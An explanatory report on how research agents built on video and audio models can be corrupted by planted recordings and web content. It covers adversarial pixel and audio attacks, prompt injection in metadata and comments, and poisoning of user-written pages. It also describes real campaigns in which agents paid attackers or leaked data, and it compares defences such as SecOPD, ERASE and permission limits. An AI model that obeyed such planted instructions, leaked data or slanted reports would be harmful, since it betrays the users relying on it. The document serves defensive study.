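An attacker can make small changes to a video's pixels instead of its sound. *FMM-Attack* (2024) claims to be the first such attack designed for video language models. Frame sampling makes these attacks harder, because changes to frames that the model doesn't receive have no effect.

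Attacks prepared on one video model have usually transferred poorly to others. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, found that FMM-Attack succeeded only 9% to 19% of the time on three models it hadn't been prepared for. Their own attack, prepared on a model for still images and applied throughout the video, had an average success rate of 58% on four models. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any wrong answer, and the attacker didn't choose the answer. The models were also much older than those of late 2026.

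*VidDoS* (2026) describes another attack, in which a pattern added to a video makes the model produce an extremely long response. In a research run, this could use up time and tokens without adding any false claims to the report.

The most worrying result for research is in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026). The study altered videos so that the open model Qwen3-VL would respond as if it had been shown a different video. Each colour value changed by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person wouldn't notice. In 46 of the 128 videos (35.9%), the replacement was complete, meaning that the model named the false subject and answered that it was present and that the real one was not. In 70.3%, the model at least answered that the false subject was present.

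Sometimes the model combined the two scenes into one plausible description. In an example with still images, it described a cat from one picture lying on the stone steps from the other. A research agent could then cite the video for something it never showed. Software that checked only for injected instructions would miss this attack, because it doesn't contain any.

These results come from a white-box attack under favourable conditions. The model had to sample exactly the frames the researchers altered, at the same resolution, and the changes didn't have to survive compression. Ordinary video compression often alters colour values by more than one step, so a platform could destroy the signal by processing the upload.

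## What would a planted recording have to do to corrupt a research report?

A planted recording can corrupt a research report only if several things happen in turn. Most tests of planted instructions start near the end of this chain, because the researchers hand the recording straight to the model. On the open web, an attacker needs all five steps:

1. The agent finds the recording in its search results.
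2. The agent chooses to open it.
3. The planted material reaches the model. Frame sampling may skip a short clip, and an agent that loads only part of a long recording may miss it.
4. The model obeys the instruction, or the planted material spoils its answer in some other way.
5. The agent has the means to do harm, which can be as simple as writing a misleading sentence.

### Multiplying the probabilities

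The chance that a run gets through the first four steps is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(success) = P(found) × P(chosen, if found) × P(sampled, if chosen) × P(obeyed, if sampled)

To illustrate with assumed rates, suppose agents carry out 1,000 research runs on a subject that an attacker has targeted. If 30% of the runs find the recording, that leaves 300. If the agent opens it in half of those, and the planted clip reaches the model in half of the runs that remain, that leaves 75. If the model then follows the planted instructions 27% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 20 of the 1,000 runs, or 2%.

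The 27% is close to the rate at which one small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fully obeyed on-screen instructions in Lu and colleagues' video test. Some of its failures to obey may have been cases where sampling missed the clip, in which case the example counts that loss twice. The other three inputs are guesses. Changing the inputs shows how much each one matters:

| Change | New input | Successes in 1,000 runs |
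|---|---|---|
| None | | about 20 |
| The metadata matches the agent's queries better | Found: 0.6 | about 40 |
| The agent opens nearly everything it finds | Chosen: 0.9 | about 36 |
| The agent loads the whole recording and misses nothing | Sampled: 1 | about 40 |
| All three of these changes | Found: 0.6, chosen: 0.9, sampled: 1 | about 146 |
| The model is much better at resisting | Obeyed: 0.01 | fewer than 1 |

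If any one step is very unlikely to succeed, the attack will rarely work, even if the other steps are likely to succeed. But an instruction in a title or description can bypass two of the steps, because the agent may see it in the search results without opening anything. With the original inputs, the attack would then succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.27, or in about 81 runs in 1,000. The true figure could be higher or lower, because models follow instructions in text and in pictures at different rates.

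An attacker could also plant several recordings. If five recordings each had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed in about 10% of runs. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the recordings would compete for the same places in the search results and a model that ignored one would probably ignore the rest.

### The same chain, measured with text

Nobody seems to have measured a whole attack that uses a recording, from planting it to corrupting the report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of attacks and defences, none of which tested a planted source from start to finish on a commercial research product.

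Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this kind of attack using text in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested three open-source agents with 176 questions on 11 topics. For each agent and topic, they picked the page of user-written content, such as a Reddit thread, that the agent retrieved most often. Their software then added about 13 words promoting a made-up business or product to the page's search extract before the agent saw it, so the live web stayed unchanged.

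| Agent | Agent received the planted text | Report named the product, if received | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. The rates are far above 2%, partly because the attack used pages that the agents already favoured and partly because an agent that reads search extracts doesn't have to open the page or find the right moment in it. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model by late 2026.

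Surrounding the planted text with more genuine material protected the reports only a little. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, the planted text was at most about 4% of what they retrieved, but reports still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs where agents received the planted text.

### Does an attacker have an advantage over an honest publisher?

Video search relies heavily on metadata, so an attacker who writes a title and description to match likely queries should have a considerable advantage over an ordinary uploader. Attackers already do this with web pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake version of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, whose operators filled the page's title and metadata with terms people search for.

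However, the attacker can't see the agent's queries, which vary from run to run, and has to outrank genuine sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting pages to rank well is hard enough to support a search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. Honest publishers can use the same methods. If a council's video description lists the streets discussed, the video may match a question about one of them as well as any attacker's could, so the attacker's advantage is mainly over uploaders who gave no thought to search.

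Whether the attack works also depends on the subject. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, planted text almost never reached the agents on two topics about dietary supplements, because the agents seldom retrieved the same user-written page for different questions. An attacker is more likely to succeed when a subject has few genuine sources, as might be true of a council meeting that no newspaper covered.

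An attacker can avoid the competition by adding text to a page that agents already find. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube product comparison for all 11 questions in one group, and Google's Deep Research agent cited one video, about cancelling an internet service, 19 times. The open-source agents used only the text on such pages, including any available comments. An attacker might therefore reach an agent by commenting under a popular video, without making a recording.

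### Lies and orders

A recording can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026), an essay for investigators who work from public sources, distinguishes content meant to convince the reader from content meant to instruct the reader's AI. Editing the council video so that the mayor seems to promise repairs to a different street would be deception, while adding a caption that tells AI systems to leave out the promise would be injection. At the fourth step in the chain, deception requires the model to treat the recording as true, rather than to follow instructions in it.

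Luo and colleagues compared the two in a closed test environment with 20 types of product. For each type, they invented five products, one of which was clearly the best, and tried to make an agent recommend the third best. Without an attack, the agent chose the best product every time. Each attack used three planted web pages, and they ran each combination of attack and amount of genuine coverage 100 times.

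| What the planted pages did | Agent chose the attacker's product, well-covered subjects | Agent chose it, thinly covered subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praised the product and instructed AI systems to recommend it | 5% | 1% |
| Introduced a made-up measure of quality on which the product did well | 16% | 28% |

The agent read pages from all three attacks in nearly every run. Praise alone had little effect because most other sources disagreed with it. The made-up measure worked better because no genuine source mentioned it, so none contradicted it. In most of these runs, the agent searched for the measure by name, and at least 96% of the reports mentioned it. The three models differed in how much weight they gave it. On thinly covered subjects, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 7.5%, even though all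 of its reports discussed the measure.

This result doesn't show that false claims always work better than instructions. The researchers tried only one form of instruction on three models, and other models have followed planted instructions nearly every time. The result also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that 13 words of promotion could get a product into a third of reports. But they counted any mention of the product, and adding a name to a list of suggestions is much easier than changing the first choice.

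False sources can also support one another. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of five false documents. Each document contained an argument leading to its conclusion and built on the others in its set. They added the documents to an open-source agent's web results, where they had to outrank genuine pages to reach the model. Across 25 questions, claims that matched the planted documents made up 26.4% of the reports' content, when claims that shape how a reader understands the subject were given more weight. Some of the matching claims may have been true, because the documents started from uncontroversial facts.

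The agent in this test read some sources before it planned its research, so false documents could influence which questions it investigated next. Those questions then led it to more of the false documents. The steps in the chain aren't always independent. A recording that the agent sees early in a run could make it more likely to find the attacker's other material, even if the recording has little effect on its own.

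### What a compromised agent could do

The possible harm depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do, but every research agent can write a slanted or false report. Dekens expects the usual result to be a plausible summary that omits a name, buries a contradiction or presents an unverified claim as fact. An investigator might then spend days on the wrong person or place. If an agent obeyed an instruction to leave out the mayor's promise, its report could mislead the journalist even if every sentence were accurate.

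The attacker may also want a citation. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every run that received it, but named the product in only about half of them. Luo and colleagues note that a false claim can gain credibility from the genuine citations around it, and that readers are unlikely to check any particular citation. Even checking may not help, because a citation can accurately reflect a false source.

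If the agent can read private files, a planted instruction could make it leak them. When an agent searches the web or opens an address, the query or address goes to somebody else's server and can contain private information. Luo and colleagues describe a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a website made an agent look up sensitive company data and send it to the attacker in this way. They also describe tests in which agents leaked private information through their search queries without any injected instruction. In those tests, agents that did better at their tasks tended to leak more.

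Some assistants can leak data without searching the web. According to ThreatCluster's *Gigazine YouTube AI Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Private Video Titles*, a security researcher showed that instructions in a video's comments could make Ask Studio, YouTube's assistant for video creators, reveal the titles of private and draft videos. Google did not classify this as a security issue.

If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, it might store a false statement or an instruction from the recording and use it in later, unrelated research. There is less evidence about this for research agents than about false reports.

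Most research agents only read from the web, but Luo and colleagues note that some newer products can also send emails, fill in forms and write code. An attacker could get such an agent to email them a file or alter a document. A single successful attack of this kind may be enough to cause serious harm, whereas a bad source is only one of several that influence a report.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

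Attackers have been putting instructions for AI systems on real web pages. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that advertised military glasses and contained hidden text telling AI advertisement checkers to approve it. One page had 24 separate injection attempts. Attackers used other sites to try to make agents delete databases, buy running shoes or send them $5,000. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertisement checker in actual use.

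Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns in July 2026. In the first, a website made to look like software documentation contained instructions for agents to pay $3 for a licence key. Zscaler built an agent with simulated money and no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were for larger amounts, so they aren't evidence that an agent paid for the key.

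The second campaign used the fake DeBank site, which two of the 26 models accepted as genuine under some conditions. None did when Zscaler also gave them the official site. Zscaler linked the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described to the attacker behind the fake documentation, so the two companies' reports overlap.

Only some of the apparent injections on the web are malicious. Google searched a large public archive of web pages and found many of them in research papers, educational posts and security articles. According to SecurityWeek, the rest included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search optimisation and some malicious attacks.

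All of this evidence concerns text, and there appears to be no public report of a real attack on a research agent through a recording. The closest case is Johann Rehberger's 2023 demonstration on Embrace the Red, which used a transcript.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Google left social media out of its search, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also notes. Searching the text of web pages also wouldn't reveal words spoken in a video. Attackers have little reason to use soundtracks while most research agents read only text. If an attack succeeded, the user might see only an ordinary-looking report.

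People have already begun trying to influence research through user-written text. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were trying to plant material there for AI systems to repeat, and changed their moderation practices. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

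## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most effective defence in published tests is training the model to ignore instructions in its source material. This training nearly stopped two small models from following spoken and on-screen instructions, and it reduced their accuracy only slightly. But most tests with sound and video used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. A model that ignores instructions can also still treat a false claim as true. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack but does little to prevent a slanted report.

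### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to add a warning about injections to the developer's instructions, but this can backfire. Hong and colleagues tested a general warning on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni with sound, images and video. In four of the six combinations of model and media type, the model fully followed the injected instructions more often with the warning than without it. For the 3B model with video, the rate rose from 26.9% to 34.8%. Telling the model to ignore any instructions in the media raised the rate in five of the six combinations, though in one case by only 0.2 percentage points.

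Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the injected instruction. In their tests, a warning reduced Kimi-Audio-7B's correct answers under attack from 45.6% to 7.5%. With Qwen2-VL-7B and still images, however, the same warning reduced how often the model fully obeyed the injected instruction, from 25.1% to 10.7%. Developers therefore need to test a warning on their own model and with each medium.

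Warnings do little against hidden signals. Chen and colleagues, who developed AudioHijack, gave Voxtral-Mini a warning with examples of normal and hijacked replies. The attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour.

### Cleaning the recording

Another defence is to damage or remove the injection before the model receives the recording. Adding random noise stopped the 3B model from obeying spoken orders, but its accuracy on recordings without an attack fell from 60.6% to 34.5%.

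Lu and colleagues also used an editing model to remove injected text from videos. Full obedience fell from 28.2% to 1.5%, but editing took nearly ten minutes per video and made answers about ordinary videos less accurate. They found no comparable editor for everyday sounds.

### Steering the model's internal state

Lu and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers gave models media containing an attack, followed by either the correct answer to the user's question or the output the attacker wanted. A simple classifier identified which instruction the answer followed, using only the activations, with nearly 100% accuracy. Shifting the activations in one direction made the model more likely to follow the user, or the attacker if the shift was reversed.

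ARGUS first checks the input for an injected instruction and intervenes only if it detects one. It then shifts the model's activations towards the user's instruction as the model writes. Too large a shift spoils the answer, so ARGUS adjusts the strength at each token. If the activations still suggest at the end that the model is following the injected instruction, a final filter replaces the answer with a refusal. These steps add only a few milliseconds.

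ARGUS reduced Kimi-Audio-7B's obedience to zero and raised its correct answers under attack from 45.6% to 58.0%, compared with 65.7% without an attack. Hong and colleagues got a much worse result with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which answered 33.1% of the attacked audio questions correctly. They also found that a version of ARGUS prepared for audio refused 96% of ordinary maths problems, although they had to approximate the full system's behaviour.

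Those refusals came from the final filter. In Lu and colleagues' own test, removing the filter raised Kimi-Audio's rate of full obedience only from zero to 1.0%, so a developer might do better to leave it out.

### Training the model to ignore injections

Training adds no cost to each answer, but only people who can alter the model can do it. Users of a commercial research agent have to rely on its developer.

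*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) separates trusted from untrusted text by putting the user's request in one type of message and outside material in another. It then inserts stray instructions into the outside material and trains the model to prefer the answer it would have given without those instructions over one that follows them.

An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the stray instruction at the end of the material in its training examples. Models could then learn to ignore whichever instruction came last, even if it was the user's. Varying the position raised the share of ordinary tool-using tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

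A research agent must also be able to report the instructions in sources such as recipes and tutorials without following them. Meta-SecAlign seems to help with this. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, Llama succeeded 78.9% of the time after training, up from 19.8%.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) addresses answers that are only partly wrong. In one example, the user asks about biodiversity, but the source material contains a request for an extra sentence about the seasons. The model trained with Meta-SecAlign explains biodiversity and then adds the sentence. A single score for the whole answer wouldn't show which part to change.

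SecOPD therefore scores each token. The trainable model answers using the attacked material, while a frozen copy of the original model receives the same material without the injection. For each token that the trainable model writes, the score is

log(probability from the frozen copy) − log(probability from the trainable model)

The sentence about the seasons scores badly because the frozen copy has no reason to write it.

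ERASE, from Hong and colleagues, applies a similar idea to recordings:

1. The researchers take a recording with a known injection and blank out that part. They use silence for sound, black frames for video and a white patch for images, so everything else stays in the same place.
2. A trainable copy of the model receives the attacked recording and writes an answer.
3. A frozen copy receives the blanked recording. At each point in the answer, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token, given the same text so far.
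4. Software measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the trainable copy to reduce it.
5. After training, the model receives recordings as they are. Nobody has to find or blank out an injection.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) over all tokens, where *P* is the frozen copy's probability for a token and *Q* is the trainable copy's. It is zero when the two copies give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens were possible, "rain" and the first letter of the attacker's text. If the frozen copy gave them 90% and 10%, and the trainable copy gave them 30% and 70%, the divergence would be 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79.

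Blanking out the injection helps preserve the model's other abilities. When the researchers used the original, shorter recording as the reference instead, the 3B model resisted audio attacks about as well. But its word error rate when transcribing speech rose to 22.1%, compared with 8.8% using the blanked version and 7.9% before any training.

These are Hong and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B:

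| Defence | Audio: correct, no attack | Audio: correct, attacked | Audio: fully obeyed | Video: correct, attacked | Video: fully obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 25.9% | 8.5% | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| Warning | 59.3% | 28.6% | 5.3% | 15.1% | 34.8% |
| ARGUS | 59.4% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 57.1% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.1% |
| SecOPD | 59.4% | 58.5% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
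| ERASE | 61.2% | 60.1% | 0.0% | 39.4% | 0.0% |

The model obeys spoken orders almost equally often with each of the last four defences, but it gets barely half as many attacked audio questions right with ARGUS as with ERASE. ARGUS stopped the model from printing the attacker's text, but the injected speech still affected most of the answer. Replacing that speech with silence changed the model's most likely next token at 72% of positions with ARGUS and 2% with ERASE.

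ERASE's lead over SecOPD is small, and SecOPD was slightly ahead on audio with the 7B model (64.2% to 63.4%). Meta-SecAlign best preserved the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

These figures come from ERASE's own tests, which used attacks that didn't adapt to any defence. Each injection also filled one continuous region, the kind ERASE trains models to ignore. In a further test with 75 different instructions, still injected in this form, the models trained with ERASE fully obeyed at most 0.2% of the time. AudioHijack spreads its signal through the sound of the recording, so blanking it out would also remove the evidence.

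### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks adapted to the defence can bypass existing protections against prompt injection. Peng and colleagues tested this by training a separate attacking model against each defended version of Qwen3.6-27B. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. The tests used text, not recordings.

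| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

SecOPD did far better than Meta-SecAlign without lowering the average score on ordinary tasks. The attacker still succeeded in about one case in eleven, and Peng and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may break the defence.

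Hong and colleagues did not test ERASE against adaptive attackers, so its near-zero attack success rates could be as misleading as Meta-SecAlign's results with fixed attacks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also report that an adaptive attack using images succeeded against a model trained with Meta-SecAlign.

SecOPD trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there, so the model's reasoning may not mention the attack. This is another drawback, because an investigator would probably want to know that an uploader had tried to manipulate the agent.

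### Detecting an attack

An agent could instead look for signs of an attack and set aside suspicious recordings. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of detecting AudioHijack.

One defence was to ask the model whether its answer matched the user's request. This caught only 28% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal recordings. It almost never caught attacks that made the model claim it couldn't hear the recording, because such a reply looks like an honest report of a technical problem. A research agent might accept the claim and move on to another source.

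Another method tried to detect attacks by hiding part of the audio from the model and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. When tuned so that the two error rates were equal, it missed between 21% and 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless audio.

The best detector examined attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its input as it writes. AudioHijack draws attention towards the recording and away from the user's request. Of the detector's alarms, 98% were correct (its precision), and it caught 93% of the attacks (its recall). The researchers then weakened the attack's effect on attention to avoid detection. Precision fell to 90% and recall to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points.

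Precision would also fall in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer than in a test. If the original test used equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 imply false alarms on about 1.9% of normal recordings. In a collection of 1,000 recordings with one attack, the detector would raise about 19 false alarms and probably catch the attack. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompted a second look, but not if the agent discarded every flagged recording.

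Detectors that look for instructions can also miss attacks that contain none. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which detectors for web agents mostly failed to catch such attacks or imperceptible changes. An edited video that falsely shows the mayor promising repairs would probably go undetected.

### Could separating the speakers protect a podcast?

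Liu and colleagues, whose attacks played commands underneath a user's speech, developed a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It splits the sound into a main voice and a weaker second track, then compares the two voices. If they differ, it runs speech recognition on the second track. CADV blocks the input only if that track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful speech.

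CADV reduced the average success rate across the ten kinds of attack from 49% to about 14%. It worked less well against some disguises, and commands in a foreign language still succeeded 29% of the time.

CADV's false alarm rate depended on the background noise. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in noise from a station, a street, a bus and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting where several people were talking.

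A podcast interview could easily meet all three of CADV's conditions for blocking, because the guest is audible, has a different voice from the host and speaks in meaningful sentences. CADV also assumes that the main voice belongs to the user, whose instructions the agent should follow, but a research agent shouldn't take instructions from anyone in a podcast. An attacker who hosts the podcast could give a malicious instruction in the main voice.

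The separation step might still be useful without the blocking. An agent could label each speaker in the transcript and flag a voice that appears for only a few seconds under someone else's speech. This would help expose a command mixed into a lecture, but not an AudioHijack signal, which doesn't need a second voice. Liu and colleagues tested CADV on live requests, so its error rates may differ on edited recordings.

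### Transcribing everything first

Transcription should filter out many signals designed for native audio models, unless the attacker targets the speech recogniser instead. Chen and colleagues didn't include transcription among their countermeasures, so AudioHijack has no measured success rate against it.

A clearly spoken instruction would still appear in a transcript, and might even be more effective as text. But developers can then use defences designed for text, including SecOPD, which has at least been tested against an adaptive attacker.

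Models are less likely to follow instructions in images than in text. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to build a defence called Pictionary, which converts untrusted documents into images and leaves the user's request as text. An agent could also convert a recording's transcript into images, though the researchers didn't test this.

The main drawback of transcription is that it loses visual evidence, which matters much less for an interview than for a silent demonstration. If the agent loads a few frames to recover some of that evidence, those frames could carry an attack through on-screen instructions or altered pixels.

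### Limiting what the agent can do

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains models to search automatically for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals use them. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI trains the agent against each new class of successful attack and uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring. This process deals with adaptive attackers better than a fixed test does, but it has to continue indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* notes that an injection also worked against ChatGPT's deep research.

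By March 2026, OpenAI was comparing the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception. A system can't rely on spotting suspicious wording if an attack looks like an ordinary request or a plausible claim. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats this as a reason for developers to change their approach.

Developers can start by limiting permissions. An agent that researches public recordings does not need to send email or read the user's private files. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to be careful with connections to outside tools, and Peng and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access they need, even when the model has strong defences.

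OpenAI's strictest setting turns off deep research altogether. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this optional mode, which is meant for users with greater security needs and became available to personal accounts in June. The mode also limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

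A less drastic design would split the work between two models. The first would watch or listen to the recording without access to search, email or private files, and return its findings in a fixed form, such as the speaker's name, a short quotation and the time. The second would have access to tools and plan the research, but wouldn't receive the recording. An injection in the recording could corrupt the first model's findings but couldn't directly make that model send a file. The main drawbacks are the extra model call and the loss of anything that doesn't fit the form.

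The quotation could still contain an instruction, so the second model needs a label showing where it came from. Meta-SecAlign's separate message type is one such label. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues assume that the agent can always distinguish trusted from untrusted material, but it could fail to do so over a long research run. If the agent copied a sentence from a podcast into its own notes and later treated those notes as trusted, the label would no longer protect it.

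Requiring the user to confirm an action gives them another chance to stop an attack. Voxtral-Mini tended to ask for permission, which held AudioHijack's calendar-and-email attack to a 59% success rate, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models with tools. But it didn't always ask, so the software around the model should require confirmation. Asking before every search would make a long research run tedious, but asking only before the agent sends a message or shares a private file would interrupt the user much less.

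None of these limits stops an attacker from changing the text of a report. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that GPT-5 carried out the attacker's action in only 0.2% of cases on a test of tool use, but followed injected instructions in 52.6% of cases on a test of written answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. Newer models may do better, but a low attack success rate on tool use evidently doesn't mean that a model's written answers are safe.

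Citations that point to a specific moment in a recording are therefore especially useful for research. For each claim from a recording, the report could give the start and end times of the passage, with either a quotation or a description of what it shows. If a hidden signal had made the model invent a promise by the mayor, a reader who played the passage would hear no such promise. Checking takes the reader time, and the agent must be able to record accurate timestamps. The citation also can't establish whether a video is genuine or has been edited, and if an attack made the agent leave out a real promise, the report would have no citation for the reader to check.
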